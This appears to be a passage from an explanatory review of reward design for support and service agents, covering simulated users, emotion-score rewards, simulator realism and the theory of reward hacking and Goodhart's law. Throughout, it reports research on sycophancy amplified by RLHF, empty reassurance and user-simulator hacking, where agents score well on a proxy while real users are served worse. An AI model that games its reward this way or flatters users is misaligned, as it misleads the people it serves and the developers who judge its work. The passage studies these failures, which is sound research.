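Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores "verifiable", a term researchers use for rewards in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with the correct one or run code against tests. They consider the emotion scores verifiable because each change follows from fixed reasoning steps about the persona, the conversation and the user's goal. The simulator also outputs the reasoning behind each change, whereas a learned reward model may output only a number. They expect this transparency and the variety of simulated users to limit reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what the designers wanted. They also checked for one common form of reward hacking, writing longer replies, and found that length alone did not explain the higher scores.

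A score can be reproducible without being valid, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read five kilograms too high. A program that marks mathematics checks answers against an independent standard, whereas SAGE relies only on a language model's judgement of how an invented person would feel. The written thoughts help a developer spot an absurd score, but they cannot confirm a score because the same model produces both.

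The reward also depends on which model plays the user. Zhang and colleagues scored the same set of dialogue agents with four different user models. The average score was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 and 64.8 with GPT-4o. The agents' rankings were similar across models, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, which supports using the scores for a leaderboard. But spot checks showed that GPT-4o rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", while DeepSeek-V3 gave lower scores to generic comfort. Training a policy with GPT-4o as its user would therefore reinforce empty reassurance more than training it with DeepSeek-V3.

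Stock phrases may get fairly high scores even from DeepSeek-V3. Wang and colleagues report that policies trained without the reasoning step tended to settle on safe replies such as "I'm here for you", yet those policies scored 61.7 and 68.3. Not all of their replies can have been like this, because a language-model judge also gave the PPO version the highest mark for practical suggestions. Still, a rise of about 50 points is not in itself evidence of deeper empathy.

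By default, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, so the policy had not simply memorised good answers. But it could have raised its scores in both stages by exploiting any quirk in what DeepSeek-V3 rewards. Li and colleagues likewise argue that researchers across the field usually check simulated users against other simulated users or language-model judges, so an improvement may reflect agreement with the evaluator more than any benefit to people.

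Wang and colleagues built a harsher version of the simulated user that hid its wishes more carefully and responded well to 33% of the strategies the agent tried, compared with 52% for the standard version. The best policy's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with this user. A harsher user should lower any policy's score, so the drop does not show that the policy had merely learned the standard user's quirks.

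A policy trained on the harsher user did worse than one trained on the standard user, whichever user it was tested with. It scored 66.4 with the standard user and 44.7 with the harsher one. The researchers suggest that a demanding user gives a weak policy too little positive feedback to learn from. The harsher user did not respond well to general encouragement that ignored its goal, as the standard user sometimes did. Making the user stricter therefore made the reward stricter, but it also lowered the trained policy's scores.

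The policy's instructions encourage the same behaviour as the reward. They describe the user as a friend and set the goal to "improve your friend's mood or to make your relationship with them closer". This suits SAGE's setting, which covers support from friends, family and peers and explicitly excludes professional counselling. A friend may reasonably aim to cheer someone up, but a counsellor with that goal would have little reason to question the watch. A high score on this benchmark should therefore not count as evidence of counselling skill.

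### How Zhang and colleagues validated SAGE

Confidence in the emotion score rests largely on the original tests of SAGE. Zhang and colleagues found that the score had a correlation of 0.82 with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire on the quality of a helping relationship. The questionnaire covers the helper's understanding, sincerity and regard for the client, and whether that regard stays constant. The emotion score also had a correlation of 0.79 with ratings of how natural, attentive and emotionally engaging the conversation was.

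Both comparisons used ratings from DeepSeek-V3 rather than from people. For the questionnaire, it rated how well the simulated user's inner thoughts matched twelve statements from a short version of the inventory. DeepSeek-V3 had also played the user, so it had generated those thoughts and set the emotion score. For the second comparison, it rated the conversations on criteria that Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn up. The high correlations show that the model's judgements are consistent with one another, but not that a client who filled in the questionnaire would have given similar answers.

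In the researchers' one check with people, four annotators read 100 points in conversations, with the same information as the simulator, and decided whether the user's emotion should rise or fall. They agreed with SAGE 85% of the time on average, and with each other 79% of the time. SAGE matched the majority view in 90% of cases. The annotators also judged about 90% of SAGE's explanations and predicted changes to be reasonable.

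This is good evidence that SAGE usually moves the score in a direction that readers find plausible. But the annotators also saw the background, which includes rules about which replies would please the user, so some of the agreement may come from following the same rules. They were also predicting a character's reaction, and did not have to judge whether a real person would react that way or whether the reply was good for that person. An annotator could correctly predict that approval would please the client with the watch and still think it was bad advice.

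### Separating the user from the judge

A designer can also have a separate model do the rating. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) does this for an AI companion from the company NatureSelect. Simulated users produce some of the conversations for the first stage of training, but two reward models, one for empathy and one for human-likeness, supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

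The human-likeness model learns to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a reply. Its training data include single messages, conversations in which a language model rewrote the last reply, and conversations with a mismatched user message. The last two kinds matter because a reward model trained without context favoured a human-sounding style, and the policy learned to produce that style even when its replies did not make sense in the conversation.

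For empathy, the team had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer the user's personality and preferences from a conversation, then write five replies and grade them from 1 to 5. The annotator who had labelled the conversation checked the results. Gemini then rewrote the weaker replies into a single best version, and the reward model learned from comparisons between this version and lower-rated replies. During reinforcement learning, the policy earns +1 on an empathy example only if its reply beats a reference reply with a grade of 3.

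Zhang, Sun and colleagues chose this method because they believe that no universal standard of empathy exists and that outside annotators would tend to reward what they themselves like. But the designers still had to give Gemini general principles of empathy to grade by, so their idea of a good reply enters through those principles rather than through rules for a particular user's reactions, as in SAGE. Counselling principles could be used instead, though the reward model would learn them only as well as the grading model applied them. This is a real limitation, because when Gemini rewrote replies it had graded 4 or 5 to improve them, the grade sometimes fell to 3, so the team stopped rewriting replies with those grades.

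### Rewarding a fall in distress

*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) bases its counselling reward on people's ratings. It starts with 1,053 conversations between pairs of people, in which the person seeking support rated the strength of their negative emotion from 1 to 5 before and after. The reward is the drop between the two ratings. A drop from 5 to 2 gives the agent a reward of 3, but if the person starts at 2, the reward can be at most 1.

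RLVER rewards the client's final emotion score rather than the change from the starting score. The two measures can rank a pair of conversations differently only if the clients start from different scores, because subtracting the same starting score from both final scores doesn't change their order.

To get more varied training data, Hong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 read each finished conversation and suggest what the supporter could have said better. Another model then continued the conversation from that point, and GPT-3.5 estimated the client's final distress, using examples with real ratings. "Hindsight" here means rereading the conversation, not seeing how the advice worked out. The designers' view of good support shapes both the suggested improvements and the choice of distress as the outcome. The researchers also had to train the model that continued the conversations on real dialogues,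 because language models without this training produced overly agreeable clients.

Fifteen people then tried the resulting agent and four others, with three conversations for each. They chose a problem from the original dataset, such as depression or a job crisis, so some may have been acting a part. Their distress fell by an average of 1.7 points with the new agent and by 1.1 to 1.4 with the others. They also rated the new agent 4.2 out of 5 for helping them find solutions, while no other agent scored above 3.4. One of the others matched it for comfort, at 3.5, but scored only 2.7 for help with solutions and reduced distress by 1.1 points.

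That is encouraging because it suggests a reward based on mood need not produce an agent that only soothes. But if the agent gave the client permission to buy the watch, their distress might fall by two points before midnight, and the agent would earn the same reward as for a conversation that lowered distress by two points and left their savings intact.

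## Where simulated users differ from real people

A program that plays the client with the watch can behave unrealistically or rate replies unrealistically, and correcting one error may not correct the other. It might set out the miserable week, the savings and the deadline in one tidy opening message. Unrealistic behaviour like this changes the probabilities p(s′ | s, a), and therefore the conversations the policy trains on. The program might also give top marks to comfort that a real person would find hollow, which changes the reward the policy receives in those conversations.

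### People in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured both errors in customer service. They used τ-bench, a test in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop, and an agent handles the customer's requests by looking up and changing records in a database. The researchers had 451 online crowd workers play the customers instead, in the same 165 tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. Three people attempted each task, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then said whether the agent had succeeded and rated it on measures such as efficiency, how human it seemed and whether they would use it again. The researchers also ran 31 language models as customers on the same tasks with the same agent.

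Their User-Sim Index averages six scores out of 100. Four describe behaviour: communication style, the amount and timing of information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each of the four averages several simple counts, such as the share of messages containing a polite word. If a count is M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\,\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

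For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. The full index is

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})\big),$$

where D₁ to D₄ are the behaviour scores. ECE is the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people, across five groups of tasks sorted by difficulty. MAE is the average gap between the model's ratings and people's ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

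Groups of participants compared with one another scored 92.7, which serves as a practical ceiling. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version of the model that played the users in RLVER, scored 76.0. Its reactions to errors were close to people's (87.6, against 93.5 between groups of people), but its communication style was not (45.1, against 87.4). More capable models were not always better simulators. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, while the weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1. Four models that other teams had fine-tuned to imitate users or sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

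The simulated users were easier to serve than real people. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. The human participant typed little more than a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, could not identify the order, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o answered the same questions in full, courteous sentences and finished in three turns. In another task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The participant just repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to go ahead and add some bags.

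This made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people but up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but lower with the four specialised models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to those models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

To study ratings separately, the researchers compared GPT-5.1's scores with participants' scores for the same conversations. GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall performance by 18%, but was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. It therefore inflated the ratings of what the agent was like to use, which are the closest to a satisfaction reward.

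τ-bench's own reward ignores satisfaction. It is 1 if the database ends in the expected state and 0 otherwise, and it had little to do with people's judgements. Participants considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned 1. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall performance were almost the same in both groups.

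Zhou and colleagues conclude that the rule-based reward misses much of what users care about. But customers cannot see the database, so some participants may have wrongly believed that a change had gone through. The benchmark also has known errors in its tasks and rewards, which could account for other disagreements between participants and the reward. An outcome check and a customer's rating also measure different things. Among conversations in which participants said that company policy had prevented the agent from helping, 81% earned the full reward, presumably because refusing was correct.

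The human baseline also has weaknesses. Participants were role-playing, and customers with their own money at stake might be less patient. The researchers used a language model to screen out conversations with poor role-playing, so the remaining conversations may be tidier than those with real customers. All participants lived in the United States. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to clinical conversations.

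Asking a model to act more like a person did not remove the differences. On 50 of the tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for real people. But uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional messages became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

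### Counselling clients who comply too readily

Simulated counselling clients tend to disclose too soon, accept the therapist's reinterpretations without objection and resolve their central problem within a single session, according to *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026). A client who immediately explains what lies behind the distress spares the counsellor most of the work, whereas a customer who volunteers an order number saves the agent only one question. *Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when an earlier simulator called Patient-ψ talked to a counselling model, 87.9% of its reactions were cooperative.

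Liu and colleagues blame the problem on the training that makes language models agreeable, which a prompt can only partly override. Sabour and colleagues blame the design of the simulators, which usually give the model the client's whole history at once without indicating what the client would hold back. The first explanation suggests retraining the model, and the second suggests controlling what it can reveal.

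To train a model on client resistance, Liu and colleagues started from 1,849 Chinese counselling conversations and looked for moments when the counsellor's words were likely to touch on a sensitive subject. A language model then rewrote the client's next reply, and up to three further turns, to show a suitable kind of resistance, such as defensiveness or avoidance. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the rewritten conversations, then used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about the client's motives before answering, with counsellors' ratings of that reasoning as the reward.

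The resulting simulator, ResistClient, cooperated in 60.8% of its reactions. Counsellors rated its realism at 2.39 out of 3, while no earlier simulator scored above 2.01, but this evidence is weakened because the same four counsellors had also checked the training data. The researchers don't report a cooperation rate for real clients in comparable sessions, so 87.9% could be too high, but 60.8% could just as easily be too low. A simulator that resisted at random would also cooperate less often. ResistClient timed its resistance better than a prompted GPT-5.1, although the test counted resistance as correct when it matched the rewritten conversations.

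PatientAct instead controls what the client discloses. Each client has a case history that covers the present problem, what triggered it, what made the client vulnerable, what keeps the problem going and what might help. The simulator divides most of this history into separate memories, each with a minimum level of trust required to disclose it. Trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and moves by 0.25 or 0.5 after an exchange, depending on how the therapist behaved and what the client is like. An anxious client, for example, loses trust quickly at any sign of rejection.

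Before each reply, the simulator chooses an emotional reaction and a behaviour that fits it. If the therapist asks about a memory the client is not ready to share, the client may go quiet, change the subject or become defensive. A client built this way might mention the watch and the bad week right away, but hide earlier debts until the counsellor had earned more trust. A counsellor who immediately approved of the purchase might never hear about the debts.

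Ten annotators with a background in psychology rated conversations from PatientAct and three earlier simulators without knowing which was which. All four simulators had talked to the same therapist model. PatientAct scored 4.15 out of 5 for realism and 3.82 for the quality of its resistance, while the next best scores were 3.52 and 3.15. But a language-model judge rated an earlier simulator higher on three of the five measures, including resistance. When the researchers put the client's whole history in the prompt, the annotators' realism score fell to 3.27, which supports their view that unrestricted access to the history makes simulated clients too forthcoming.

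In *CARE-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had practitioners correct the simulated clients directly. The researchers drew 500 client profiles from published Chinese counselling cases. Ten psychologists talked to a simulation of each client and noted what seemed right or wrong, and the researchers turned these notes into an average of five principles per client. One client, for instance, should first reject suggestions stubbornly and only later reveal how helpless they feel. A language model checks every draft reply against the client's principles and revises any reply that breaks one.

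Two psychology professionals then spoke to 50 of the clients with and without the principles. On seven-point scales, the principles raised the clients' authenticity from 5.85 to 6.25 and how much they challenged the counsellor from 3.83 to 4.08. Both gains were statistically significant, but even with the principles, the clients were only moderately challenging.

Difficult clients expose weaknesses that compliant ones would hide. Wang, Sun and colleagues tested six models as counsellors and found that most kept the conversation harmonious instead of pointing out contradictions in what a client said. With ResistClient as the client, eight models encountered resistance at rates from 38% to 52%. Counsellors scored each model's handling of it between 1.61 and 2.14 out of 3.

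These results support using resistant clients for testing, but none of the three teams checked whether training against its clients improves an agent. Training against a more demanding client may not produce a better agent. In RLVER, the policy trained on the harsher simulated user performed worse, whichever user it was tested with.

### Simulator hacking

An agent that trains with one simulator for long enough can learn habits that work only on that simulator. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this user-simulator hacking. They trained agents on tasks such as arranging business travel under company rules, with a reward based on how closely the final database matched the correct one. The simulated user didn't rate the agent, but it made the requests and answered the agent's questions, so an agent could still increase its reward by finding phrasings that drew out extra hints.

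The researchers trained the same model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 simulating the user both times. They changed only the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. The user's answers were highly predictable at a temperature of 0.1 and varied more at 1.0. The agent trained with the more predictable user earned higher rewards, and its rewards rose faster.

Versions of both agents from different stages of training then took a customer-service test in which another model, GPT-4.1, played the customer. On retail tasks, the agent trained with the predictable user improved until roughly step 600 or 700 and then declined sharply, even though its training reward stayed high. The agent trained with the varied user held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. The decline disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2, the training simulator, played the customer, so a developer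 who tested only with that simulator would have missed it.

Zeng and colleagues infer hacking from this pattern of scores, but it could also arise if the agent had become used to one user's phrasing without exploiting it. In both cases the agent became worse at serving an unfamiliar customer while appearing successful by its reward. As a remedy, they tested a higher temperature, which makes one model's answers more varied but not more human. They also suggest using several different models as users, with varied personas and less orderly behaviour.

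The experiment also shows that a simulator can still cause harm when the reward is objective. The database determined the score, so the agent could benefit only from the simulated user's behaviour. In a system like SAGE, the agent could also exploit quirks in the simulator's scoring.

### Training the same assistant with different users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of simulator affects an assistant's performance with real people. They trained copies of one small assistant (3 billion parameters), changing only the simulated user. One copy was trained with a language model instructed to role-play a person, and another with the same model after fine-tuning on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT. Two separate judge models scored every conversation, so the simulators did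 not set the rewards.

The researchers then recruited 283 people, each of whom worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, participants saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the one they preferred. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which was no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing user.

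When the assistant was trained and tested with the role-playing user, its average score from the judges rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. The same assistant scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned user, while the assistant trained with that user scored 82.5. Switching users did not hurt the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user, which scored 88.7 with the role-playing user despite never having encountered it. Suh and colleagues suggest that a user trained on real messages exposes the assistant to a wider range of behaviour, and they recommend testing with unfamiliar simulators as a cheap check before a trial with people.

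Better role-playing helped somewhat. The researchers tried starting each conversation with a real person's message, and then also gave the simulated users traits such as impatience. They tested the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of real user requests with a checklist for each answer. The assistant trained with basic role-playing satisfied 53.6% of the checklist items. Real opening messages raised this to 56.6%, and adding traits raised it to 57.7%, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user reached 61.5%. Using a larger model for the simulated user brought a significant gain only when that model was fine-tuned, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that general capability alone does not make a model a faithful user.

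Compared with basic role-playing, the fine-tuned simulated user raised checklist scores by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where success depends mostly on getting the answer right. Counselling is more like creative writing because so much depends on responding to the other person. However, the study did not include counselling, and messages to ChatGPT may be a poor guide to how people talk to a counsellor.

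*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) models users' ratings as well as their behaviour. Before each message, the simulator writes a short private assessment, including a thought, a rating from 1 to 5 and whether the user is about to criticise or praise the assistant. Records of real conversations do not contain such thoughts, so the researchers had a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, infer them and trained the simulator on the results. In these data, users criticised the assistant in 14% of turns and praised it in about 1%, so a designer who relied on explicit praise would have very little to learn from.

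In 909 conversations about mathematics or writing documents, the correlation between simulated ratings and those people had given was 0.40 for a simulator with 12 billion parameters and 0.30 for a model of the same size that was only instructed to act as a user. With 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.34, too close to distinguish reliably. Even the best of these simulators therefore left most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

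The improvement had little effect on the trained assistants. A small assistant satisfied 28.8% of WildBench's checklist items before training, 40.5% after training with ratings from a prompted user, and 41.4% after training with ratings from the new simulator. The difference between the two trained versions was not much larger than the variation between repeated test runs. A language model marked the answers, and no live users took part. The clearest gain was that taking the reward from the simulator used less than half the computation of adding a separate judge.

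### A perfect copy of the user

Naous and colleagues restricted the simulated thoughts to things a user could notice, such as the format of an answer or a missed instruction, and excluded judgements that require knowledge the user lacks. This is the right choice for imitating users, but it means a realistic simulated patient with a cold would rate a doctor without knowing whether an antibiotic could help.

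Even a simulator that copied the behaviour and ratings of real clients exactly could reproduce the reward mismatch. If most real clients preferred approval of the watch to exploration, most simulated clients would too, and training would still favour approval. The simulator would match people on the User-Sim Index, and its scores would not reveal the mismatch. Trials with real users can also miss it. Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues chose the replies they preferred, so the win rate of 58.1% shows that the assistant pleased them more often, and an expert editor might have chosen differently.

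Realistic behaviour in simulated clients is still useful to a developer who wants good counselling. A client who hides their debts until they trust the agent gives it practice in getting clients to disclose such things, provided that the reward credits it for doing so. Realistic ratings may be less useful. A simulated client who preferred exploration more often than real clients do would lose points on the index for inaccurate ratings, but a policy trained on those ratings would behave more as a supervisor would want.

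## Why optimising a proxy reward can lower professional quality

Even if a simulator predicted clients' ratings perfectly, the developer would still have to decide how heavily to train on them. Light training may make a counselling agent better by a supervisor's standard, but heavier training on the same ratings may make it worse. A single reply to the client with the watch shows why.

### The penalised objective and its solution

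For a single prompt, the expected reward minus the drift penalty is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The penalty also guards against errors in the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that a policy trained on the reward alone might exploit these errors. Developers usually apply the reward once, at the end of the reply, and spread the penalty over the reply's tokens (words or parts of words).

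The earlier calculation with the watch already used the policy that maximises J:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

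Z cancels when we compare two replies. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the resulting ratio:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

For a given β, the odds of one reply over another depend only on their starting odds and the gap between their rewards. Lowering β magnifies the effect of that gap.

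### The watch again, with numbers

Suppose the client rates replies out of 10 and a supervisor scores them on the same scale. Approval gets 9 from the client and 2 from the supervisor. The exploring reply gets 7 and 9. The brush-off gets 3 from both. The starting model approves with probability 0.1, explores with 0.5 and brushes the client off with 0.4, so its mean rating is 5.6 and its mean professional score is 5.9. Training on the client's ratings gives these results:

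| β | Approve | Explore | Brush off | KL divergence | Mean rating | Mean professional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 0 | 5.60 | 5.90 |
| 5 | 18.0% | 60.3% | 21.7% | 0.09 | 6.49 | 6.44 |
| 2 | 32.9% | 60.5% | 6.6% | 0.39 | 7.40 | 6.30 |
| 1 | 59.3% | 40.1% | 0.6% | 0.94 | 8.16 | 4.81 |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 8.4% | under 0.1% | 1.88 | 8.83 | 2.59 |

The mean rating rises throughout. The professional score peaks at about 6.51, near β = 3.3, and then falls well below its starting value.

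As β decreases, a reply gains probability as long as its rating is above the current average. The average starts at 5.6, so approval and exploration both gain probability from the brush-off. Most of this change is good by the supervisor's standard, because the supervisor rates exploration much higher than a brush-off. Once the average passes 7, at a β of about 2.9, exploration is also below average and starts losing probability to approval. The professional score starts falling slightly earlier, because approval is also replacing brush-offs and the supervisor rates approval slightly lower.

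The point at which approval overtakes exploration also depends on their starting probabilities. Exploration is initially five times as likely as approval, and approval overtakes it when β falls below about 1.24. If exploration had been 500 times as likely, approval would overtake it only when β fell below about 0.32. A starting model that rarely gives bad replies can therefore be trained further on a flawed reward before they become more likely than good ones, but not indefinitely.

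Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When training is light, the change in any measure of behaviour is approximately its covariance with the reward under the starting policy, divided by β. The covariance is positive when replies with above-average rewards also tend to score above average on the other measure. The covariance between the client's ratings and the supervisor's scores is 3.86 under the starting policy but −3.29 under the policy for β = 1. By then the brush-off has almost disappeared, and the client and supervisor disagree about which of the remaining replies is better.

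The sign of the covariance can differ from prompt to prompt. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. They then used best-of-N, which draws N replies from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N produced more agreement with false beliefs on the prompts where agreeing replies scored higher on average and less on the others, so an average over all prompts could hide the increase.

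### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers try to use them for control. A later reformulation is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it.

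*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can fail. One of them, regressional Goodhart, comes from noise. If a rating equals a reply's true quality plus independent random error, choosing highly rated replies also selects for errors that raise the rating. When quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a reply rated four points above average has an expected true quality only two points above average. Higher-rated replies are still better on average, though by less than the difference in ratings.

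Extremal Goodhart occurs when training leads the agent to produce replies unlike those on which the measure worked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then rewards answers that are far too long. Similarly, in the watch example, a high rating among the starting model's replies mostly means that the agent did not brush the client off, but among the best-rated replies it means that the agent approved.

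Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the measure without changing what it stood for. Clients may thank a counsellor after a helpful session, but an agent does not help them more by coaxing them into saying thank you. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

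How much harm optimising a proxy reward can do depends partly on the tails of the reward's error, meaning how often the reward is wildly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that long-tailed errors favour the strong form.

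Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty gives little protection against errors in the proxy reward if absurdly high rewards are not too rare. A policy can then raise its average reward without limit by producing replies that earn such rewards slightly more often. Its KL divergence from the starting model stays close to zero, and its replies are no better on average. The two reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, meaning that absurdly high rewards were too rare for this to work.

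A rating from 1 to 10 is capped, which prevents this catastrophe but not the decline in the table. Kwa and colleagues guarantee good outcomes only if errors are independent of true quality, an assumption they think fails in practice. It clearly fails in the watch example, where the client rates the worst reply 7 points above the supervisor's score and the best reply 2 points below it.

### When a proxy is harmless

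*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy reward as hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward. In its example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but a reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

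This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but a policy can also choose at random, as a language model does. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, every proxy is hackable except a constant reward, which gives the policy nothing to learn from, and one that ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

A proxy can rank every reply correctly and still fail to meet this condition. Suppose the client changed their ratings to 9 for exploration, 8 for the brush-off and 2 for approval, which matches the supervisor's order. An agent that always brushed the client off would have a mean rating of 8 and a professional score of 3. An agent that explored half the time and approved half the time would score 5.5 on both. The first agent would have the higher rating but the lower professional score, so the proxy is hackable.

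Even so, penalised training on these ratings would not lower the professional score at any value of β. Two measures that rank the replies in the same order cannot have a negative covariance under any policy, so by Shapira and colleagues' result each further step of training raises the professional score or leaves it unchanged. This assumes that training reaches the exact solution for every prompt. A proxy can therefore be harmless in practice if it ranks the replies to each prompt correctly, even if the sizes of the gaps are wrong. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

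*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less strict definition. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under a starting policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. The client's original ratings qualify as a proxy, with a correlation of 0.56. By this definition, the agent has hacked the reward at β = 1, where the true reward is lower than before training, but not at β = 2, where it is below its peak but still higher than before training.

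Declines in the true reward are common but not inevitable. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, paired randomly generated true rewards with proxies of varying similarity in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward fell from an earlier peak as optimisation increased. This figure is weak evidence of how often counselling rewards fail, because clients' ratings are not random.

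They explain this geometrically. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy until it reaches a face and has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. In the watch example, the policies form a triangle with one reply at each corner. Training first moves the policy away from the brush-off to the opposite edge, then along that edge from exploration towards approval.

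### Measuring the curve

Measuring the rise and fall with people would require an enormous number of judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, on which the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

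$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Under best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and has disappeared at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula from tests with N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to 60,000.

In the watch example, the mean professional score also rises and then falls as N increases in best-of-N selection. Keeping the client's favourite of three replies raises the score from 5.9 to 6.72, but keeping the favourite of sixteen lowers it to 3.30.

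Larger proxy models and more comparisons both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than chance. A larger policy began with better replies and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, and that correcting for reply length did not remove the decline.

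Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat training as picking the best of many candidates whose quality is normally distributed. The best of m candidates is about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average, so each further gain requires many more candidates. A limit K on the KL divergence restricts how selective the policy can be, and the number of comparisons M restricts how many candidates the developer can tell apart. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as

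$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

They tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. Log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. This means the KL divergence that a reward model can safely support grows only with the logarithm of its data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 6.2 to the natural logarithm, and doubling the data again adds only 0.7.

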